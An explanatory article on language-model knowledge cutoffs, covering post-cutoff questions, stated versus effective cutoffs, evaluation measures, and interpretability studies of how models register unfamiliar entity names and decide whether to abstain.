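# Teaching language models to recognize questions that postdate their training data

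## Knowledge cutoffs and the choices open to a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. It learns language and facts from an enormous collection of text that ends at some date, the model's *knowledge cutoff*. People also ask it about elections, products, laws and discoveries that came later. A *post-cutoff question* is one whose correct answer depends on something that happened after the cutoff. A model that doesn't recognize such a question may respond with an *invention*, a specific and confident answer that isn't based on knowledge. A model that does recognize it can respond that it lacks the information or, if it has the tool, search the web.

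### Where the cutoff comes from

Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, they gather text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts the next token well. In post-training, they use further examples and feedback to turn the result into a usable assistant. For example, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's crawler collected web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, the training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, and GPT-6 Astra reached the European Union market on 3 September 2026.

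The vast majority of developers keep a model's weights fixed after release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a critique of how researchers test models on predicting events. One obvious reason is cost. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, and no company repeats a run of that size every day to add the latest news.

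A released model then stays in service for a long time. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's specifications page for developers, the model's training data ends in August 2025, and the company released it on 5 February 2026 and will not retire it before 5 February 2027. By then the model will lack more than seventeen months of events. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026. Some users prefer an old model. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could rediscover the ideas of recent research papers. They chose six models with cutoffs between June 2024 and August 2025 and left out newer ones that might have been trained on the papers.

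The time between cutoff and release has shortened. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 as the end of the training data and 24 July 2026 as the release date. But the company has also committed to keeping the model available for at least a year, so most of the gap between the cutoff and the current date accumulates while the model is in service.

### Why one model can have several dates

Anthropic gives two dates for each model: a "training data cutoff", when the data used ends, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event for years, first in news reports and later in encyclopedia entries, analyses and passing mentions in texts about other things. Data that ends in July therefore includes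 only the first small part of what will be written about June. The two dates can also be the same, as with Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic gives May 2026 for both.

Other developers' dates are harder to compare. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) collected official cutoff statements for ten models. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge reaches only to January 2025. For four models of the Chinese Qwen family, the paper found no official date. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the company's own training summary says that the crawler ran into May and some data arrived as late as 6 August. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* offers one explanation for such a mismatch, which is that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while material from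 later stages can add a little newer information.

European law now requires a date as well. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must give the month in which they last obtained data for any stage of training, including post-training. The Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Developers can still answer vaguely. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticises Anthropic's phrase that "some data was collected up to" a given date, and OpenAI's wording for August is much the same. Readers can't tell from such wording how much of the text is that recent or which subjects it covers.

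Strictly, a knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains no text. Researchers also measure an *effective cutoff*, the date after which a model's tested knowledge of events declines. *LLMLagBench* (2025) often places the effective cutoff earlier than the stated one, while Li and colleagues sometimes place it later.

### Six kinds of question

Suppose someone asks a model questions in December 2026, and the model's training data ends in August 2025. The model should simply answer a question about the French Revolution. Six other kinds of question need more care. In the table, *abstention* means that the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know.

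| Kind of question | Example | Suitable response with a search tool | Suitable response without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated event after the cutoff | Which AI model did OpenAI put on the European market on 3 September 2026? | Search | Abstain, giving the cutoff as the reason |
| New entity, no date in the question | How many tokens can GPT-6 Astra take in at once? | Search | Abstain, without denying that it exists |
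| Familiar entity whose facts have changed | Which Claude model does Anthropic advise developers to start with? | Search | Give the remembered answer and its date |
| Obscure old entity | Who ran the village school in Little Snoring, Norfolk, in 1893? | Search, and abstain if nothing turns up | Abstain |
| Invented entity | What does Claude Madrigal 3 cost per million tokens? | Search, then correct the premise | Abstain, and query the name |
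| Event that has not yet happened | Who won the 2028 US presidential election? | Correct the premise | Correct the premise, if today's date is available |

A *new entity* is a person, product, work or event that did not exist, or that nobody had written about, before the cutoff. For this model, GPT-6 Astra is a new entity. The schoolmaster of Little Snoring is not new, but his name may survive only in a county archive, and Claude Madrigal 3 does not exist. All three are *unfamiliar entities*, meaning that the model can recall nothing about them, so it can't distinguish these cases from memory. Replying that there is no such model would be correct for Claude Madrigal 3, but for GPT-6 Astra it would be a *false denial*, which tells the user that something real but new does not exist.

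This matters less when the model has a search tool, because looking up the name is a sensible first step in all three cases and the responses differ only after the search. Without a search tool, the model has to rely on other evidence, and the question's wording may help. A year, or a phrase such as "latest" or "this week", is a *temporal cue*, and the question about 3 September 2026 contains an explicit one. The kind of thing being asked about may also help. Shakespeare's plays form a closed and heavily documented list, so a model can reject an invented play from memory with some confidence. The list of AI products grows every month, so a model's failure to recall one is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

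Training data that stops in August 2025 has no result for either the September 2026 release or the 2028 election. A model can tell only from today's date that the release can be looked up and the election has no answer yet.

Methods that look for gaps in a model's knowledge have trouble with familiar entities whose facts have changed, because the model still has an answer. For example, a model whose training data includes a lot about Anthropic can readily name an older Claude model when asked which one to start with, but Anthropic's *Models overview* now recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5. That mistake does little harm, but the same problem arises in medicine. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) collected 1,709 verified changes in recommendations from successive versions of 275 clinical guidelines. In each case, a model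 may have extensive knowledge of the condition but give outdated advice.

### EvoWiki: stable, evolved and uncharted facts

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that covers part of this scheme. It compares snapshots of Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, from September 2021, when a fact should already have been well established in the training text; January 2024, which stands for the knowledge cutoff; and May 2024, the time of the test. A *stable* fact is the same in all three snapshots, an *evolved* fact was in the first and has changed since, and an *uncharted* fact appears only after the cutoff. The dataset is limited to facts about people, each checked against the matching Wikipedia pages, and has 3,819 questions on stable facts, 3,491 on evolved ones and 2,954 on uncharted ones.

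In EvoWiki, evolved facts are those that have changed about a familiar entity. Uncharted facts include both new entities and new events in the lives of people the model has read about. EvoWiki has no invented people or future events, so it cannot show whether a model would reject a false premise.

Tang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the questions without giving it any documents to consult. On questions that needed a single fact, it scored 31.6% for stable facts, 10.8% for uncharted ones and 7.0% for evolved ones. Counting answers that used to be right raises the score for evolved facts to 24.6%. Outdated answers outnumbered current ones by about five to two, as one would expect if the model had retained what it learned before the facts changed. The categories are imprecise, because the rule for evolved facts lets in some changes from before January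 2024. A database entry can also appear long after the fact it records became true, which may explain part of the 10.8% score for uncharted facts.

The same experiments suggest how well a model can use new information once a gap is recognized. When a retrieval program supplied fifteen passages from a collection that included the relevant Wikipedia pages, Llama's score on uncharted facts rose to 72.7%. Its score on evolved facts reached 49.0%, or 72.7% with outdated answers allowed, so it still gave the old answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Even when the researchers supplied only the sentence containing the current fact, the model gave an outdated answer about 8% of the time. They suspect a conflict between what the model learned in training and the text it is given. Further training on the new documents helped much less than retrieval, and the best method reached 17.3% on uncharted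 facts and 10.3% on evolved facts. The results show that adding a missing fact is easier than replacing an outdated one, though they come from a small 2024 model, and larger recent models may well use supplied text better.

### Four measures

Studies in this field often use two pairs of measures, one for how well a model notices post-cutoff questions and one for how well it answers questions. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, half of them post-cutoff, the model abstains whenever it flags a question as new and answers the rest.

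| | Flagged as new, no answer | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff questions | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Older questions | 10 | 36 | 4 | 50 |
| All questions | 50 | 38 | 12 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of post-cutoff questions that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of older questions that it flags by mistake, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Neither figure means much alone, since a model that flagged every question would have 100% recall but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

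The *joint error rate* is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, 12 of 100, or 12%. It measures how often a user who asks a question gets a false answer. *Selective risk* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, 12 of 50, or 24%, and it indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. If the model also withheld a random half of its 50 answers, the joint error rate would drop to about 6%, but selective risk would stay at about 24% because the remaining answers would be no better than before. A guarantee that "the error rate" will stay below some limit therefore needs to specify which of the two rates it limits. Conformal abstention, for example, provides such a guarantee by using labelled examples to set a confidence threshold.

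Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marked each response right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so its joint error rate was slightly higher. Its selective risk was higher only if wrong answers increased by a larger percentage than right ones.

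The results also depend on the mix of questions. If recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 20%, but only 10 of the 100 questions are post-cutoff, the model flags 8 of those and 18 of the 90 older ones. If every flag started a search, more than two thirds of the searches would be for older questions, many of which the model could have answered from memory. Such a *needless search* wastes time and money. In a *missed search*, the model answers without searching even though the answer lies outside its knowledge, and the user gets an invented or outdated answer.

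### From noticing to searching

A *search trigger* is the rule or learned behaviour that determines whether a model searches before it answers. Noticing that something is new could serve as one if it were reliable enough. High recall would not be enough, because the model must also act on what it notices and the search must lead to a correct answer, so failures at each step compound. If a model flagged 80% of new facts, searched every time it did, and then matched Llama's accuracy with retrieved passages on EvoWiki's uncharted facts, it would answer about 58% of questions about new facts correctly through search.

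## What a model knows about its cutoff and today's date

The simplest way to detect a post-cutoff question is to compare the date of the event it asks about, the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date.

| Order of the dates | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The event came before the cutoff | Answer from memory |
| The event came after the cutoff but before today | Search or abstain |
| The event lies after today | Correct the premise |

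The rule can fail even when all three dates are right. The model can answer "Which city will host the 2028 Summer Olympics?" from its training data, even though 2028 is after the cutoff, because the organisers chose Los Angeles in 2017. "Which of the Claude models released in 2024 can developers still use?" contains a date before the cutoff, but the answer depends on which models Anthropic has retired since. Getting the three dates is a more basic difficulty.

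### Where the three dates come from

A model has no clock, so today's date has to come from outside it. In *importance of time information in gemini and current time handling*, a developer writing as tanaikech (2025) asked Google's Gemini for the current date through its API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. Gemini replied that it didn't know. The developer fixed this by putting the date in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the user's first message.

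According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps use a system prompt to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. This prompt doesn't apply to the API, so a company that builds a product on the API has to add the date itself. Even in the apps, someone who returns to a conversation after a week may be talking to a model that has last week's date.

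A model's cutoff is hard for it to learn from pretraining text, because people wrote that text before the model existed and nothing in it marks where the collection ends. The developer can supply the date in post-training or in the system prompt. Otherwise the model has to estimate it, and the estimate is often too early. In the *LLMLagBench* comparison, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic states. Anthropic also notes, in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message with a different cutoff may be accurate.

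A model gets the date of an event from the question or from its own memory. This is easiest when the question gives a full date. If the question uses "last week," the model also needs today's date, and if it uses "during the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina," the model needs to recall when those games take place.

### The year a model implies and the year it states

A model that isn't told the date still writes as if it were in a particular year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured that year in two ways.

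The first method uses grammar. The researchers gave a model a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and measured the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" place 1960 in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" place it in the present or future. They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The *implied year*, which the paper calls the associative current year, is the first one for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past forms. The second method is to ask the model directly. The *stated year* is its average answer to ten prompts such as "Today, the year is".

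The researchers tested the implied year on 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. A version of the test that added a month to the fragment had an average error of 0.75 years, even though it gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, whose data ended in December 2023.

An older method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), did much worse on the same models, with an average error of 2.71 years. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions the model predicted best. This method was off by six months for each of the five models with the earliest data, but by about four years on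 average for the other eight, where the grammar test was off by just over one year. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of a source a model's knowledge most resembles, and that version can be years older than the newest text in the training data.

The implied and stated years have different origins. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 family of models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could follow both years through training. The 1-billion-parameter model's implied year was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining, on a large web collection, and 2023 after the second, on a smaller curated one. Counts of how often each year appeared with each tense in the data moved in the same direction, so the model probably picked up its implied year from those patterns.

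The model gave a consistent year only after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Before this step, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. Afterwards, it answered 2023 every time. To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. The model consistently answered 2021 when they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, and 2223 when they added 200 to every year. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions therefore seems to make the answer consistent, and the years in the examples help determine the answer.

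### What happens when the prompt gives the date

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change both years with a system prompt. They fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model on examples that began with "The current year is 2023", then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 in place of 2023. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

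Larger models gave mixed results. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both stated the prompted year every time. Their implied year matched the prompted year in 53.3% of cases for the 27B model and only 1.1% for the 9B model. Direct edits to the weights of the OLMo 2 model could change either the stated or the implied year, but an edit aimed at one left the other almost unchanged.

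A model may still be able to compare dates despite these results. It would have to read today's date in the prompt and compare it with two others, and the stated-year results suggest that reading the date is easy for a model with the right fine-tuning. The test was also harsh, because it counted only exact matches and most of its 351 years were decades or centuries from the training data. A deployed model's training data is usually only a year or two old.

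The results suggest that a model may treat the end of its training data as the present when nothing prompts it to make an explicit comparison. It may then describe the newest product it has read about as the newest on the market, even with a later date in its system prompt. The researchers didn't test this directly. Their closest experiment asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was right at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time, and 81% of the time they gave a real answer that was already out of date by then. The fine-tuned versions gave that answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time.

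### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model's knowledge becomes sparse well before its cutoff, but the date comparison assumes that it knows about events up to that point. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed a database of about 100 million facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, extracted by a program that asked the model for facts about one subject, then about every new name in the answers, and so on. About 2.7 million of the facts had a usable date. The number of these per year peaked at 2020 and dropped sharply around the model's stated cutoff of June 2024.

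Deaths are a useful check because people die at a fairly steady rate. The database covers about 1.2 million people but has only 232 deaths in 2024, with fewer than 20 from June onward. Only about three quarters of the facts in the database are correct, so some of the late dates may be invented. The database also records what the model produces without being asked about a particular person, and the model might recognise more if asked directly.

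One reason for the decline is that most writing about an event appears long after it, as the gap between Anthropic's two cutoff dates suggests. Another, which Cheng and colleagues found, is that newly collected web data contains a lot of old text. They examined the training data of RedPajama, an open model, which included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions older than 2023, because Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had picked up old copies from across the web. Deduplication software missed many of these copies because they differed slightly from one another. The model's knowledge of Wikipedia most closely matched the versions from 2019.

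Developers can counteract this. The Pile, an older training collection, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on the same collection without the repeats best matched an earlier date.

A model can be wrong about even a very famous event that happened before its training data ends. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, seven months after Donald Trump's inauguration, so a date comparison would class the inauguration as something the model knows. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny it, partly because it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic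 removed the line for Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge reaches January 2026.

The size of the gap varies between models. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated American financial facts, such as the inflation rate or a company's share price in a given month. They excluded from scoring any question that a model could reliably get right by repeating the previous month's figure or always choosing the most common outcome. They counted a model's knowledge as ending when its accuracy fell more than halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance. In a separate round, the model also had to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value".

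| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Last quarter of measured knowledge | Last quarter of frequent claims to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third of 2024 | Third of 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | Third of 2024 | Fourth of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | First of 2023 | Second of 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | Second of 2021 | First of 2023 |

The stated cutoff works well for GPT-5. Llama-3.3-70B stopped giving these figures reliably two and a half years before its stated cutoff, but for nearly two of those years its responses still indicated that it knew them. The exact quarters when these changes occurred depend on where the researchers set the threshold. Monthly prices are also an unusually demanding test because few people write about any one of them, and the same model would probably do better on elections.

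GPT-5's claims were unreliable in the other direction. It answered 76% of the scored questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It also chose the right answer for 61% of those it said it didn't know, where guessing would give about 27%. These claims may still be honest, since a model may be unable to produce a share price of 55.51 but still pick it out as the most familiar of four options. But a system that searched whenever GPT-5 said "I do not know" would make many needless searches.

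### A sharp boundary for major news

Forecasting questions show a much more abrupt change at the cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. All had been resolved by the time of the test, some before every model's cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

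The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, the latter barely better than always forecasting 50%. To check whether the later questions were harder, the researchers scored the forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question, before anyone knew the outcome. People scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard.

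The timing of the change also suggests that the models relied on memory. In quarterly scores, GPT-5.1's error rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff around the end of that year. On questions from the last three months of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek's error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. The two models had similar errors on questions that came after both cutoffs.

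This is compatible with the gradual decline in GPT-4.1's facts because the two studies measure different things. Metaculus questions cover events such as wars, elections and treaties, which newspapers report heavily within days, and a model needs only a faint memory of the result to lean towards yes or no. The model had to produce the deaths in the GPT-4.1 database unprompted, and most were of people who received far less coverage. The forecasting study found a similar pattern, since the advantage on earlier questions was large for geopolitics and close to zero for business figures. The stated cutoff is therefore a reasonable boundary for a date comparison when the question is about major news. For minor facts, a cautious system would set the boundary earlier, perhaps by a year or more, and accept some needless searches.

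### Telling a model to respect an earlier cutoff

If a prompt could move a model's cutoff back, researchers could tell a new model to forget everything after 2022 and treat questions about 2023 as post-cutoff. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced tests of this idea and found that it works only in part.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, and told it to assume a cutoff no later than the year of the event. The model correctly answered no 72.0% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when it first restated its cutoff and recalled relevant facts with their dates. Questions that a later event affects only indirectly were harder. On these, GPT-4o succeeded 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 25.1% when told to think step by step, perhaps because the extra reasoning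 brought up the facts it was supposed to ignore.

A model told to ignore everything after a certain date may still use what it knows, even when it appears to comply. In the forecasting study by Li, Wang and colleagues, an instruction to use nothing after 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap between the earlier and later questions, and the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned a forbidden fact. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) proposes auditing any model for such leaks by giving it the same decision with the true date, no date and a false date. A study of post-cutoff questions therefore needs events that actually happened after the model's cutoff.

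### Questions that contain no date

Comparing dates also requires a date for the event, and many questions don't give one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether a model would infer the date from the event's name. They replaced the year in their grammar test with 29 phrases such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", covering events from 2010 to 2028. The OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for games taking place years after their training data ended. These are small models, and a larger one allowed to reason before answering might first recall that Los Angeles hosts the games in 2028 and then compare the dates.

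This method works only because people wrote about the 2028 games years in advance. A model whose training data ends in August 2025 has seen no text about GPT-6 Astra. If someone asks about the size of GPT-6 Astra's context window, the system prompt can supply today's date and the cutoff, but neither the question nor the training data gives a release date to compare with them. The model can use only the name and any internal signal that the name is unfamiliar.

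## How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Experiments on several models suggest that an unfamiliar name can be enough to reveal a gap in a model's knowledge, even without a date. Before it writes the first word of an answer, the model registers that it has nothing to recall, but a further step determines whether it abstains.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and every layer updates those numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones but never backwards, so the activations at the end of "LeBron James" can reflect the whole name but not the words that follow it. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the end of the prompt into a probability for each possible next token.

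Researchers often look for patterns across the whole list instead of interpreting one number at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds such patterns. Researchers train it to rebuild the model's activations by adding up patterns from a dictionary of many thousands, each multiplied by a strength. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the number of patterns used, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*, and it is active on a token when its strength there is above zero. For example, one latent might be active on city names and another on text about illness.

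A latent can be active on some kind of text without affecting what the model does. *Steering* tests for an effect. While the model processes a prompt, researchers add the latent's pattern to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × pattern

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If the response changes as predicted, and random patterns of the same size don't have the same effect, then the pattern can at least produce the behaviour.

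### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used these tools on three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Some labels are probably wrong, because a model can correctly guess a fact about an entity that wasn't in its training data, or can have learned about an entity but not the facts tested.

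The researchers then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name, and gave every latent a *separation score*:

score for unknown entities = share of unknown entities that activate the latent − share of known entities that activate it

A latent active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for unknown entities. The score for known entities is the share of known entities on which the latent is active minus the share of unknown ones.

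In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose from layer to layer until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The middle layers also had the best latents in the other two models. To find a latent that worked for any kind of name, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

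The chosen latents respond to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-entity latent, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-entity one. Improbability alone can't explain the signal, even though "Joordan" is an unlikely word after "Michael". Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's activity with the probability the model had given to the token across a large sample of web text, and the correlations were all below 0.07.

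### Making a model decline or invent

The researchers tested whether the latents affect abstention by steering the post-trained versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase about lacking the information. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some of the questions. When the researchers added the unknown-entity pattern, it refused almost all of them for every type of entity. Adding the known-entity pattern reduced refusals slightly, and editing the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unknown-entity pattern reduced them greatly.

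The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity pattern didn't reduce refusals at all.

The autoencoders had learned their patterns from the base models, before any post-training to decline questions. The same patterns still changed how often the post-trained models declined, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

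These interventions were strong, adding a pattern about twice as large as the activations. One test question was where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B made up an answer, Berlin. With α at 200 or 300, it answered that it had no access to such details, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500, still within the range the researchers used, its answer described him as a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset are basketball players. Steering shows what a pattern can do when exaggerated, and the pattern's influence in normal use may be smaller.

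Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible reason why a model recalls no facts about unknown names. Some attention heads in the later layers attend to a name and extract stored information about it. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and steering with the unknown-entity pattern reduced their attention even to known names. The pattern may therefore suppress recall as well as encourage refusal, though in Gemma 2 9B the top unknown-entity latent had little effect on attention.

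The signal is also separate from a model's answers about what it knows. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a certain player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### Songs released after the cutoff

None of this involves new entities, so the researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after August 2024, the cutoff they give for the models.

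| Share of new songs that activated | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| the known-entity latent | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But the unknown-entity latent would detect only 53% to 76% of new songs. A classifier that used many latents might do better.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may overlap with the training data. This is especially likely for songs, whose titles are often everyday phrases or the titles of older songs. The signal often appeared for new songs, but the test had no comparison group of little-known songs from before the cutoff, so it can't show that the songs' newness caused the signal.

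### A default refusal in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are similar to latents, and traced how some features switch others on or off. They found that a group of "can't answer" features is on by default. When a user asks about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

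The same failure can occur without any intervention. Anthropic found that a model may recognise a name, suppress its default refusal and then have nothing to recall. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and when Anthropic suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this suppression when asked about a less famous researcher.

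The evidence for this account comes from a few short prompts. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people need a few hours to understand the results even for a prompt of tens of words. In one intervention, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### Early commitment and late correction

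Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the signal leads to behaviour in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions have no definitive answer in the first collection, come with a passage that lacks the answer in the second, and come with a set of documents that is missing a necessary one in the third.

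Their measure uses the scores that a model gives to every possible next token just before it begins its response. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and the researchers treated all others as the beginning of an answer:

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full response 97.6% of the time.

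The margin contained information about whether a question was answerable. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time. This figure, the AUROC, would be 50% for guessing. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered many of them despite some internal evidence against doing so.

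To find where this happens, the researchers gave each attention head and each of the other main components an adjustable gate that could weaken its output. They trained the gates to push the margins of answerable and unanswerable questions apart, then applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of all components, formed the "circuit". The components that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model abstained, its margin kept moving towards an answer through the first 80% of the layers, then dropped sharply.

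Strengthening the late components isn't a good remedy. Raising them to as much as three times their normal strength reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate network that took each component's contribution as input worked better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and cut refusals of answerable questions to 12.7%. The individual contributions therefore contain information that is lost when the model adds them together.

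### Where the accounts agree and differ

All three studies found that, before a response begins, the model already carries information about whether it can answer, and they changed responses by altering the parts of the model that carry or use this information. They differ on what the model does by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless recognition suppresses the refusal. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a push towards answering builds up first, and a later push towards abstaining often fails to reverse it. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity signal seems to drive refusals directly, since adding or removing it had large effects while adding the known-entity signal had a small one.

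Differences in post-training may explain part of this. The questions also differ, because an unanswerable question can be about a very familiar subject. In Anthropic's account, the familiar subject would suppress the default refusal, which could look like an early commitment to answer. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test new or invented names, so their circuit is better evidence about why a model fails to act on a gap than about how it registers an unfamiliar name.

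Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found the two steps at different layers of one newer model, Gemma-4-12B, with a pattern for familiarity readable at layer 30 and a separate pattern for refusal at layer 44. The experiment used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. Pushing activations away from familiarity raised refusals about the famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards it lowered refusals about the other two groups from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented their biographies. Brzezinka derived the patterns from the same athletes used to test them, so the effect on other names could be smaller.

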